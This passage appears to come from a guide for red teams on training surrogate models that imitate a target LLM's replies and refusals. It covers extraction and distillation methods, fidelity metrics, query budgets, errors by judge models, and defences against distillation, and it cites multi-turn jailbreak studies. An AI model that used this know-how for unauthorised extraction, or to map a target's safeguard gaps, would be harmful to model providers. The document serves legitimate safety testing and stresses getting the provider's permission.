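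Calculating a divergence directly requires the target's probabilities, which a black-box tester seldom has. But the surrogate's average log loss on the target's replies equals KL(T‖S) plus a constant that depends only on the target. Testers can therefore use log loss to tell which of two surrogates has the lower divergence, but not how large either divergence is.

Some services return the probabilities of a few likely words. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) used these to calculate the *log-odds* of an answer, ln P(yes) − ln P(no), and compared eleven models on 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions. They left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models returned no probabilities.

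For one pair, an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the closed GPT-4o, the squared correlation between the log-odds was 0.66. When questions were grouped by their correct answer, it fell to 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other, so much of the match came from both models tending to answer correctly. A surrogate could likewise appear to match its target's confidence because both refuse obviously harmful messages and answer obviously harmless ones. Testers can check for this by calculating the match separately for each kind of message.

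Chlenski and colleagues also deleted one sentence at a time and compared how much each deletion changed the models' log-odds. Across pairs of one open and one closed model, the median squared correlation was 0.67 for the log-odds and 0.40 for these changes. Models that gave the same answer often relied on different sentences. If the same holds for refusals, a small edit to a message could change the surrogate's decision without changing the target's.

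| Measure | What the tester needs from the target |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate, kappa, precision and recall | One reply per test, reduced to a label |
| Ceiling on agreement | At least two replies to each of a sample of tests |
| BERTScore | The full text of one reply per test |
| Log loss | The label or text of one reply per test; the probabilities come from the surrogate |
| Difference in log-odds | The probabilities of two possible answers |
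| Kullback–Leibler or Jensen–Shannon divergence | The probabilities of all outputs under comparison |

### Six ways of copying a model

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods of building response imitators under the same conditions. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a public model that the researchers queried as if they could see only its text output. Each surrogate started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each method had a budget of 1,000 queries. Four methods drew their queries from a shared pool of real users' messages (80%) and questions from public data sets (20%). Model Leeching put queries from the pool into templates, while QEDKS expanded three starting queries into 498 template queries and 499 follow-up questions.

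The researchers measured capability as average accuracy on six public tests of knowledge and reasoning. They measured fidelity as the rescaled BERTScore F1 between the surrogate's and the target's replies to 3,000 other prompts, and repetition as the share of four-word sequences in a reply that repeated an earlier one.

| Method | What the surrogate learns from | Accuracy | BERTScore F1 | Repetition |
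|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The target's full replies | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | Only the answer, extracted from each reply | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LoRD | The target's replies compared with two of its own | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| SODA | SeqKD first, then preferring the target's replies to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| GAD | A second model that tries to tell its replies from the target's | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |
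| QEDKS | Full replies to its template and follow-up queries | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |

SODA had the highest accuracy, QEDKS the highest fidelity and Model Leeching the least repetition. Some of these leads are tiny (SODA beat SeqKD by 0.02 percentage points), and the paper gives no margins of error. The gap between accuracy and fidelity is much clearer. Model Leeching came within 0.07 points of the best accuracy but had the lowest fidelity, because it learned the target's answers but not how the target phrases a reply.

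The comparison does not show how much the surrogates learned from the 1,000 replies, because it includes no scores for the 8-billion-parameter model before training. That model belongs to the same family as the target and may already have resembled it. SeqKD's fidelity was 0.343 with only 100 queries, slightly higher than with 1,000, and fell to 0.139 with 10,000 as repetition rose. In separate experiments with Qwen models, the surrogate started from a model without instruction training, and SeqKD's fidelity after 1,000 queries was −0.019.

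In the Qwen experiments, a stand-in model also matched the target more closely than trained surrogates did. The target and several smaller models answered the same 508 multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public relative of the target that had not been trained on its replies, gave the same answer as the target 70.5% of the time. Three surrogates trained on 1,000 replies did so between 25.2% and 46.7% of the time. Some of the stand-in's agreement must come from answering correctly, so the result doesn't establish that it would make the same mistakes as the target.

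None of these scores measures refusals or unsafe replies. A red team can use them to choose an imitation method, but not to estimate how many of the target's failures the surrogate would share.

### What to hold out for testing

A fidelity test should use replies that were not used in training. Liu and colleagues took their 3,000 test prompts from the same shuffled pool as the training prompts and removed only prompts that were identical apart from capitals and spacing. The pool could still contain close paraphrases, and every kind of message in the test set was also in the training set, so the scores describe fidelity on kinds of prompt the surrogate had seen in training. Larsen's filter also removed prompts whose text was nearly identical to that of an earlier prompt.

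In a conversation, the input for each later reply includes the earlier messages and replies. If a team assigns individual turns to training or testing at random, some test inputs will contain text the surrogate was trained on, and it could score well by recognising the conversation. For example, 40 conversations of five turns give 200 pairs of message and reply. If 20 random pairs form the test set, almost every one will have another turn from its own conversation in the training set. Keeping each conversation entirely in one set prevents this overlap.

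Red teams write many variants of a successful test, so even when whole conversations are held out, they can closely resemble the training data. To measure how well the surrogate matches the target on new topics, a team can divide its conversations into, say, eight topics, train on seven, test on the eighth, and repeat this for each topic. Comparing the results with scores on familiar topics shows how much fidelity is lost on new ones. The familiar-topic score is enough if the team will only use the surrogate to screen new variants of old tests, but exploring new subjects requires the score on held-out topics.

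Turns from the same conversation also give less information than independent replies. If the surrogate's errors within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, then 200 replies from 40 five-turn conversations give about as much information as 67 independent ones. To calculate a confidence interval, a tester should resample whole conversations, much as Chlenski and colleagues resampled whole prompts instead of individual sentences.

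### Errors by the judge

Whenever a judge supplies the labels, its errors affect the fidelity score. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a formula that relates the true failure rate to the rate a judge reports:

reported rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe replies that it flags by mistake. Suppose the target fails on 5% of tests and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 4%. The judge will report a failure rate of 8.3%, and nearly half of the failures it reports will be false. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected reported success rates for the judge's precision, and in one comparison the attack method that had looked most successful was the least successful after the correction.

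The judge's errors can have a larger effect on measured fidelity. Suppose a surrogate fails on the same tests as the target in the last example, and the judge makes its errors independently on the two sets of replies. The labels will agree 91.8% of the time and kappa will be only 0.46, even though the match is perfect. But if the surrogate has copied a phrase that misleads the judge, the judge will make the same mistake on both replies, and the match will look closer than it is.

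Judges also disagree with one another and sometimes label identical text differently. On 35,005 replies, Larsen's two judges agreed 89.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. Among prompts to which a model had given five identical replies, one judge gave those replies different labels for 1 of 643 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B.

This difference between models matters because a tester might check the judge on the surrogate's replies, which require no queries to the target, and assume that it is just as reliable on the target's. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates cannot in general carry over from one system to another. Goel and colleagues found one possible cause. They had nine judge models mark other models' answers, and each judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers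 controlled for accuracy. These judges marked answers as right or wrong, so the size of the bias may differ when judges assess safety.

The tester should therefore have people label some replies from both the target and the surrogate, and estimate the judge's error rates on each model separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such labels to correct the reported rate and computes a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. When failures are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to estimate the TPR. The tester can instead sample more of the replies that the judge flagged, provided that every reply has a known chance of selection and the calculation gives less weight to replies that were more likely to be chosen.

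## Learning a target's responses from few queries

Most surrogates that imitate a target's responses are trained by supervised fine-tuning on its replies, called SeqKD in the comparison of six techniques. The procedure is the same for 200 replies as for several million, but a surrogate trained on 200 learns the target's tone and layout and very little about its rare decisions.

### The imitation procedure

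The choice of prompts limits what the surrogate can learn. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes local imitation, which copies a target on one task, from broad imitation, which tries to copy everything the target does. A red team needs something closer to local imitation, so it should draw its training prompts from the same pool as its test prompts. It should also include harmless prompts, or the surrogate will have no examples of where the target stops refusing.

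The tester then sends each prompt, with any conversation history, and records the full reply, the date, the settings and the model version if the service reports one. The tester leaves out requests that failed because of a network error but keeps those that a filter blocked, because the block is part of the target's behaviour. Discarding blocked requests would remove some of the target's firmest refusals from the training set.

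Training compares the surrogate with the target one token at a time. Let x be the prompt and its history, and y₁, …, y_L the tokens of the target's reply. The *token-level loss* for that reply is

−[ ln p_S(y₁ | x) + ln p_S(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p_S(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1}) ]

where p_S is the probability that the surrogate gives to the token the target actually wrote. Training adjusts the surrogate's weights to lower the average loss over all the replies. The tester's own messages appear in x but add nothing to the sum. Gudibande and colleagues did the same: they marked where each user message and each reply began, and calculated the loss only on the replies.

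In this formula, the surrogate always predicts the next token from the target's earlier words. When the tester uses the surrogate, it must instead continue from its own earlier words. One unusual word can lead it to produce text unlike its training data, and the loss doesn't measure how well it recovers. Methods such as LoRD and SODA use the surrogate's own replies in training, but neither clearly beat SeqKD in the 1,000-query comparison.

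The last step is to calculate the loss on held-out replies. The loss on the training replies keeps falling as the surrogate memorises them, but the held-out loss eventually starts to rise, and the tester should stop training at that point. Holding out 40 of 200 replies leaves only 160 for training, and 40 are too few to assess rare failures. With *cross-validation*, the tester trains five surrogates, each on a different set of 160 replies, and tests each on the other 40, so that every reply is used for testing once. This takes five times the computation but no extra queries.

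### Why style comes before substance

Training on a few hundred of the target's replies can't add much to what a base model knows. It mostly changes which of its existing abilities the model uses and how it words the result. Almost every reply shows the target's tone and layout, so the surrogate gets hundreds of examples of them, but it may get only one example of a particular fact or a particular kind of unsafe reply.

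The loss also gives rare decisions little weight. Suppose a target writes bulleted lists in 90% of its replies and gives unsafe help in 1%. A surrogate that uses lists only half the time has an extra loss of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 per reply. A surrogate that gives unsafe help a tenth as often as the target has an extra loss of 0.01 ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999), or about 0.014. Correcting how often the surrogate uses lists therefore lowers the loss about 26 times as much as correcting how often it gives unsafe help. A tester who watches only the average loss could see it fall steadily while the surrogate remains useless for finding failures.

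Gudibande and colleagues documented the gap between style and substance in 2023, when several projects claimed that small open models trained on ChatGPT's outputs had nearly caught up with it. Vicuna's makers, for example, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. To test such claims, Gudibande's team fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. For broad imitation, they used conversations that people had already posted online: about 50,000 examples from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research data set and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers.

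About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each reply. They rated around 70% of the best imitator's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on every automatic test, which covered exam knowledge, factual questions and programming, the broad imitators did no better than their base model, and sometimes did worse. When asked to compare two machine-learning methods, the best imitator used the same structure as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

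Local imitation worked much better. Starting from ten factual questions and answers, the researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones and trained a model on those alone. Its accuracy on that kind of question improved significantly and quickly approached ChatGPT's.

The models in this study are now several generations old, and the tests measured whether answers were correct, not whether they matched ChatGPT's. Its warning about human judgement still applies to surrogates, because a surrogate that sounds like the target in a few replies may have copied only its style, which is the easiest part to copy. The success of local imitation is more encouraging for a red team with a narrow subject, though it used 6,000 examples, 30 times a budget of 200 queries.

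### What a small sample misses

A surrogate can't learn a type of failure from data that contains no example of it. If the failure occurs on a fraction p of prompts, the probability that n independent queries contain no example is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 200, this is about 13%. The table gives worked examples for other rates.

| Share of queries with this failure | Chance that 200 queries contain none | Chance that 1,000 contain none | Queries for a 95% chance of at least one |
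|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 59 |
| 1% | 13% | under 0.01% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 67% | 14% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 37% | 2,995 |

The last column is close to 3/p, an approximation known as the rule of three. By the same rule, a tester who sees no failures of a certain type in 200 queries can say with 95% confidence only that their rate is below about 3/200, or 1.5%.

Randomness in the target makes failures harder to catch. If 1% of prompts can trigger a failure but each does so only one time in five, the failure rate per query is 0.2%, and a team that sends 200 queries has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing the failure. Targets also have many kinds of failure. If there are 20 unrelated types, each occurring on 1% of queries, the team should expect to miss two or three of them with 200 queries.

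A surrogate can seldom learn a failure from one example. A team would need about 1,570 independent queries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least ten examples of a failure that occurs on 1% of queries. The surrogate might need very few examples if its base model already tends to fail in the same way, but it might need more than ten if the base model never does.

Conversations produce more replies, but a target that has become suspicious by the second message will probably still be suspicious at the fifth. If n conversations have m replies each, and two replies in the same conversation have a correlation of ρ, the replies are worth about

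n·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The divisor appears because correlation makes the average of the m replies in a conversation vary more, multiplying its variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 200 conversations of five replies with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 1,000/3, or about 333. With a correlation of 0.1 the figure would be 714, and with a correlation of 1 it would be 200, because the later replies would add nothing.

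Whether long conversations are a good use of queries therefore depends on whether the budget limits conversations or messages. If it allows 200 conversations of up to five replies each, using all five is better, because the replies are then worth 333 independent ones instead of 200. If it allows 1,000 messages, sending them separately gives a more precise estimate of an average than grouping them into 200 conversations. But single messages can't show how the target behaves late in a conversation, so a team that plans multi-turn tests needs some of each.

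The formula applies to estimates of averages, such as a refusal rate, and is only a rough guide to how much a surrogate learns. It can overstate how well a sample covers rare failures. If a failure depends entirely on the subject of a conversation, and 1% of conversations have that subject, a sample of 200 conversations has a 13% chance of missing the failure, however many replies each conversation has.

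### The capacity gap

A small student model can't reproduce everything a much larger target does, even with unlimited replies to train on. This difference in ability is called the *capacity gap*. The target's replies may rely on facts the student hasn't learned or reasoning it can't carry out. Training on those replies can teach the student to give confident answers in the right format without the knowledge behind them.

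The gap affects safety tests too. If the target writes harmful code that runs and the student writes code that doesn't, a judge that checks whether the code works will record a failure only for the target. The student may also fail to reproduce subtle refusals, because a stronger target can recognize harm in an indirect request that the student misses. A student that can't match the target exactly will also spread its probability too widely. The token-level loss penalizes the student heavily for giving almost no probability to something the target wrote, but only lightly for giving a little probability to many replies the target would never write. As a result, the student can show failures that the target doesn't have.

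Gudibande and colleagues concluded that improving the base model helped more than adding imitation data. In their experiments, scores rose steadily as the base model's size increased from 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, but hardly changed as the amount of imitation data increased. They used size as a proxy for quality and noted that better pre-training data could also improve a base model. A base model that is good at the target's tasks won't necessarily refuse the same requests as the target, so their conclusion applies more to the quality of the surrogate's answers than to its safety decisions.

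More recently, in *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained modern base models as students on 500 question-and-answer pairs from GPT-4.1. The table gives the accuracy of their 8-billion-parameter Llama student. In the passive method, Model Leeching, the researchers fixed the questions in advance. In the active method, a program chose each question based on how the student was doing.

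| Test | Before training | After passive queries | After active queries | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 62.0% | 75.5% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 55.3% | 74.3% | 74.9% | 80.1% |
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 24.7% | 44.7% | 43.1% | 64.9% |
| FOMC (US monetary policy) | 41.0% | 48.5% | 54.0% | 67.1% |
| HeadLine (financial headlines) | 78.7% | 80.4% | 83.9% | 88.3% |
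| FPB (tone of financial reports) | 65.9% | 66.7% | 68.8% | 73.0% |

With active queries, the student closed between 41% and 79% of its gap to the target, which is consistent with the 2023 finding that local imitation works better than broad imitation. Some of the gain may have come from learning to use knowledge the student already had, so we can't conclude that it learned that much medicine or finance from 500 answers. Another student, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, rose from 41.9% to 68.5% on the test of tone, where the untrained Llama model already scored 65.9%. Gemma may have started that far behind because it handled the form of the task poorly.

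These experiments used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a form of parameter-efficient training that freezes the base model's weights and learns a small correction to some of them. For a table of d × k weights, LoRA learns two thin tables with r(d + k) numbers between them, for a small r, and adds their product to the original. With a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights and r = 16, it trains about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million that full fine-tuning would change. This saves memory and makes it practical to fine-tune a larger base model or to train five surrogates for cross-validation. Having fewer numbers to adjust may also limit memorisation, but LoRA can't supply a failure that the data doesn't contain.

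Synthetic data can supply new prompts, but not the target's replies to them. Suppose a team has another model write 5,000 variations on its 200 prompts, then copies each original reply to all the variations of its prompt. This assumes that the target would respond to every variation the same way, and the surrogate will learn that assumption whether or not it is true. Synthetic prompts help when the team has queries left but its prompts are too similar. They can also teach the surrogate general skills that don't depend on the target, such as following a conversation.

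Active query selection aims to avoid using limited queries on questions the student can already answer. In the system by Li and colleagues, the student answers a pool of candidate questions, and the program selects the one whose answer has the highest *perplexity*, a measure of the student's uncertainty (the exponential of the average token-level loss). The target answers that question, and the student trains on the result. If the two answers differ too much in meaning, the program asks the target to explain the student's mistake. At regular intervals, the program also picks a question from a neglected topic. Removing the feedback component lowered accuracy on MedQA from 62.0% to 58.9% but hardly changed it on FOMC.

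Perplexity is a poor way to find the surrogate's confident mistakes. If the surrogate wrongly assigns a high probability to a refusal, the program will rank that message low and may never collect the reply that would have corrected the surrogate. Active selection also produces an unrepresentative set of replies, so estimating how often the target fails requires a separate random sample.

### How much do more queries help?

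*SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations of a model's decisions, recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries, instead of reporting only the final score, and comparing how many queries each method needs to reach the same fidelity. Either comparison would let a red team judge whether another 200 queries are better used for training data or for testing.

A student model can make most of its accuracy gain early in the query budget. On MedQA, the Llama student of Li and colleagues rose from 49.0% to 59.5% with the first 150 queries and gained only 2.5 points from the next 350. It passed 74% on PubMedQA after 300 queries and reached about 84% on HeadLine after 250, close to its final scores on both. Li and colleagues say that the 59.5% already beat both rival methods at their full budgets, but they report 60.5% for one of those methods, EvoKD.

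The figure of 500 may also understate how many queries these results required. The published algorithm counts steps, and a step that calls for an explanation sends the target a second message. The target also answers some opening questions before the count begins. *SoK* raises a similar problem with explanation services, where a single request may run the model many times, and asks researchers to state whether they are counting requests or model runs.

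Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, measured agreement instead of accuracy, with GPT-4.1 as the target and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the surrogate. After 500 queries, the two models gave the same answer on 62.3% of questions in MedQA, 50.2% in a second medical test, 41.5% in a legal test, and 28.4% and 37.8% in two tests of financial calculation. Agreement on medical questions rose to 68.5% with 1,000 queries. Results varied by about one percentage point between repeated runs, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

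Doubling the number of queries cut the disagreement rate by about a sixth, from 37.7% to 31.5%. If every further doubling also cut it by a sixth, 90% agreement would take about 84,000 queries. This estimate is only illustrative, because two points can't establish the shape of a curve. The paper doesn't report how often the Llama model agreed with the target before training, so the share of agreement that came from imitation is unknown.

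More data can make a surrogate worse. In the six-method benchmark, SeqKD's text similarity dropped sharply at 10,000 queries. In the 2023 experiments, more data lowered some test scores, and Gudibande and colleagues suspected that the conversational style of the training data conflicted with the format of the tests. These findings can't be combined into a single curve because the studies measured different things on different targets. For the same reason, *SoK* does not rank methods across papers.

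The newer studies all used students with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they don't show how much a larger student would gain from the same few hundred replies. None of the curves covers refusals or unsafe replies, and accuracy may level off after far too few queries for rare failures to appear in the data.

### What the replies leave out

A reply is the end product of a process that the tester can't see. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer and show the user only a summary or nothing at all. If z is this hidden reasoning and c is the set of hidden instructions that the operator has given the target, the probability of a reply y to a prompt x is

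p_T(y | x) = Σ p_T(z | x, c) × p_T(y | x, c, z)

with the sum taken over every possible line of reasoning z. The surrogate trains on pairs of x and y, so it can learn only the left-hand side. Two prompts may get the same refusal for unrelated reasons, one because the target recognised a dangerous subject and the other because it distrusted the stated purpose. A surrogate that sees only the refusals has to guess which features of the prompts mattered, and it may guess wrongly on the next prompt.

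OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a model's hidden reasoning as especially valuable training data because it can contain information that the final answer omits. OpenAI has also made this reasoning harder to obtain. In its internal tests, automated attempts to recover it succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. An outside tester should plan to work from final answers, perhaps with summaries of the reasoning.

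Hidden instructions cause less trouble if they stay the same. If an operator has told the target to discuss only cooking, the surrogate can learn to refuse to discuss other subjects without seeing the instruction. The surrogate stops matching the target when the operator changes the instruction, or when the system adds different material to each request, such as a customer's records or search results. The surrogate has no access to that material, so the differences it causes in the target's responses look random.

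When a filter blocks a request, the tester often gets a fixed message, and a surrogate can learn its wording from a few examples. Learning when the message appears is harder. An output filter checks a draft that the tester never sees and that can vary between runs, so the same prompt may get through one time and not the next. A filter may also respond to particular words where the target would respond to meaning, and the surrogate has to learn both rules from replies that don't reveal which one applied.

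The provider can also update any of these parts without announcing it, so data collected over several weeks may describe two different targets. Small changes are almost impossible to detect with few queries. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 5% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, a tester would need about 430 random replies from before the update and 430 from after it. Sending the same prompts both times can reduce this number. The simplest precaution is to collect the replies within as short a period as possible and record the dates.

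### Industrial distillation and the defences against it

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of copying its Claude models through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, a scale that no red team approaches. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The attributions are Anthropic's own, though it says industry partners corroborated some of them.

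The total is 16,000 times as large as a budget of 1,000 replies, so whatever those companies achieved is little guide to what a tester could achieve. According to Anthropic, the campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use, and copies made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A red team, by contrast, wants to copy the pattern of those safeguards, including their gaps. The campaigns also illustrate how quickly a copy goes out of date. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

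In response, providers have made large-scale copying harder, and some of their measures can affect authorised testers. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced new safeguards that it estimates cut the harvesting of reasoning data by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists usage caps, account bans for persistent offenders and a two-stage classifier that blocks suspicious requests. No independent audit has confirmed the results, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

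For a tester, the most direct effect is missing data. Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%, but that rate may not hold for red-team messages, which differ from ordinary ones by design. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, even when the model produced no reply, and that several developers had to change their software to suit the new restrictions. One restriction stops API accounts created since 31 August from altering certain parts of the earlier context with two recent Claude models, KultureGeek reports. This could affect testers who replay a conversation with a modified history.

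Some detectors look at the overall pattern of traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare the meanings of 1,500 incoming queries with those of past ordinary traffic and raise an alarm if the two sets differ too much. The detector flagged every batch that consisted entirely of copying queries and only 0.3% of ordinary batches. But the ordinary batches came from public collections of user chats, reading questions, news and reviews, so the 0.3% isn't an estimate of how often the detector would flag a red team. A safety test repeats a few sensitive subjects in many versions, and could easily differ from ordinary traffic as much as a copying campaign does.

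Other defences change the target's replies, which may be harder to notice than a block. Dai and Dong propose a defence that monitors queries for signs of copying, then adds remarks to the replies that point toward obsolete or marginal topics. Questions about those topics get correct answers, but the answers are of little use to the copier. With 500 queries, the defence reduced the surrogate's agreement with the target on MedQA from 62.3% to 54.1%. Agreement fell by 3.8 points when the copier picked queries at random. None of the 8,242 test questions that stood in for ordinary users' queries triggered the defence, but the paper doesn't test it on safety evaluations. If a red team did trigger it, the surrogate would learn the added remarks as part of the target's normal style, and the team would be measuring replies that ordinary users never see.

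Liu and colleagues, whose benchmark covers six copying methods and ten defences, describe defences that hide a statistical signal in the target's replies so that the provider can later recognise a model trained on them. A tester's surrogate would also carry this signal, which is harmless if the provider has agreed to the testing. But a defence that changes the wording of the replies may also change the behaviour the surrogate is supposed to copy.

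The sampling defence by Diao and colleagues reduces what a group of accounts can learn together without lowering the quality of each reply. In its simplest form, which ignores the content of the queries, K accounts that send T queries each all receive the same T outputs. The gap between the copy's performance on its training data and on new data then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). For example, five testers who sent 200 queries each from separate accounts would learn only as much from their 1,000 replies as from 200. The full version links only similar queries, so the loss would depend on how much the testers' queries overlapped. The defence would not affect a team that works from one account.

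A tester can avoid most of these problems by arranging the test with the provider. The provider can exempt the tester's account from defences against copying while leaving the safety filters on, or at least disclose which defences were active. Anthropic says security research programmes are among the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and it has tightened verification for its own, so the arrangement is likely to take time.

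The agreement also needs to cover the surrogate, because permission to test a model does not necessarily include permission to train another model on its replies. Anthropic said the campaigns broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, but also called distillation a widely used and legitimate method. OpenAI objects to the use of a model's outputs without authorisation. Neither statement settles whether a provider would accept a small surrogate built only to find safety failures. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy institute, has warned that badly drafted rules against distillation could criminalise standard academic benchmarking. Terms differ between providers and change over time, so a team should get written permission before it collects data. The permission should state whether the team may train on the replies, who may use the surrogate and when the team must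 delete it.

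## What is lost when conversations are split into single turns

Fine-tuning needs pairs of input and output, so a team that has recorded conversations with a target must decide how much of each conversation to put in the input. The target wrote each reply with the whole conversation in view. Its reply is a draw from

P(reply | history, message)

where the message is the tester's latest one. If the input leaves out part of the history, the surrogate has to predict the reply without something the target may have used to write it.

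### Three ways to cut up a conversation

In a harmless five-turn conversation about a household budget, the user first asks for a Python function that adds up the expenses in a file. In the next three messages, the user asks the model to total each category separately, skip rows with no amount, and sort the categories from largest to smallest. The model replies each time with a revised function. The fifth message is "Now do the same for income", and the model writes an income function that keeps all three refinements.

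Each method in the table turns this conversation into five training examples, one for each reply. The surrogate always learns to output the target's reply, and the methods differ only in the input they give it. The table shows the input for the fifth example.

| Method | Input for the fifth example | What the input lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Latest message alone | "Now do the same for income" | The language, the file and all three refinements |
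| Full history | The first four messages and replies, then the fifth message | Nothing |
| Shortened history | The fourth message and reply, then the fifth message | The first three exchanges |
| Summarised history | "The user has a Python function that totals expenses by category", then the fifth message | The skipped rows and the sorting |

The first example is the same under every method because the first message has no history. The second, "Total each category separately", makes little sense alone. The shortened history works well here because the fourth reply contains the whole function, including the earlier refinements. If the model had sent only the lines it changed, a surrogate given only one earlier exchange would have no information about the skipped rows. A summary can cover the whole conversation in a few words, but whoever writes it has to guess which details will affect the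 next reply.

Splitting does little harm if the history stays in the input. Let m₁, …, m₅ be the messages and r₁, …, r₅ the replies. A team that trains on the whole conversation at once, and counts only the target's words, minimises

−[ ln P_S(r₁ | m₁) + ln P_S(r₂ | m₁, r₁, m₂) + … + ln P_S(r₅ | m₁, r₁, …, r₄, m₅) ]

where P_S is the surrogate's probability. A team that cuts the conversation into five examples with full histories minimises the same five terms, one at a time. The only extra cost is computation, because the five examples contain 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 exchanges of text instead of five.

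The format of the conversation history may not matter much. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) pasted complete conversations, including the model's replies, into a single user message. Two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had nearly the same internal activations as when they processed the text as a normal conversation. The experiment used only five conversations.

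### What dropping the history costs

A surrogate that reads only the latest message can at best learn

P(reply | message) = Σ P(history | message) × P(reply | history, message)

with the sum taken over every history that came before that message in the training data. This is the target's average behaviour over all those histories. A message like "Now do the same for income" can follow any number of conversations, and the target's reply will be different each time. A response imitator trained on such examples will write a function that suits somebody else's conversation. For a decision predictor, identical inputs carry contradictory labels, and no setting of its weights can fit both.

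Information theory gives the size of the loss. With the history, the lowest average log loss that any surrogate can reach is the average of −log₂ P(reply | history, message). Without the history, it is the average of −log₂ P(reply | message). The difference is the *conditional mutual information*:

I(reply; history | message) = average of log₂ [ P(reply | history, message) / P(reply | message) ]

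With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. It is 0 if the target's output depends only on the current message, and positive otherwise. A larger surrogate or more training data can't recover this loss, because the missing information isn't in the input.

Suppose the target refuses a certain message 90% of the time after history A and 10% of the time after history B, and the two histories are equally common. A surrogate given the history can predict refusal after A and compliance after B, and will be right 90% of the time. Its lowest average log loss is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits. For a surrogate given only the message, the overall refusal rate is 50%, so any prediction is right half the time and the lowest average log loss is 1 bit. Dropping the history therefore raises the lowest log loss by 0.53 bits per reply and lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points.

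The average also depends on how the team collected its data. If 80% of the conversations in the team's next round of tests have history A, the target will refuse the message in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%, of them. The surrogate will still predict 50%, so its prediction will be wrong even though the target hasn't changed.

When the training data omits the conversation history, the history's effect on replies looks just like randomness in the target. A tester can separate the two by sending the same message several times with the same history, then repeating this with other histories. Differences among replies to the same history come from randomness in the target. If replies agree within each history but differ between histories, the surrogate needs the history as input.

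A surrogate trained without the conversation history can also make fewer mistakes than its target, which is just as unhelpful to a red team. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real conversation in which a user asked for code that used one method of data analysis and, three messages later, asked the model to use another. When the model's earlier reply was in its context, it carried over a setting from the first method and introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code. A surrogate trained on the latest message alone could not learn when such bugs occur. Most of the unsafe conversations in the last Nova tournament involved vulnerable code, so errors that spread from one reply to the next could be among the failures a team most wants to find.

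### How much history changes safety behaviour

The most informative experiments keep the final message fixed and vary only what comes before it. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) sent eight models 50 real cybersecurity questions of ambiguous purpose from a public forum. They tested three conditions: no history, a history written by the researchers in which the assistant had refused the request, and one in which it had accepted the request.

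Across the 400 question-model pairs, the models complied 75.3% of the time with no history, 57.8% after the refusals and 81.0% after the acceptances. Seven of the eight models complied more often after acceptances than after refusals. The gap between the two was 23.25 points in the main experiment and 15.7 points in a smaller set of repeated runs.

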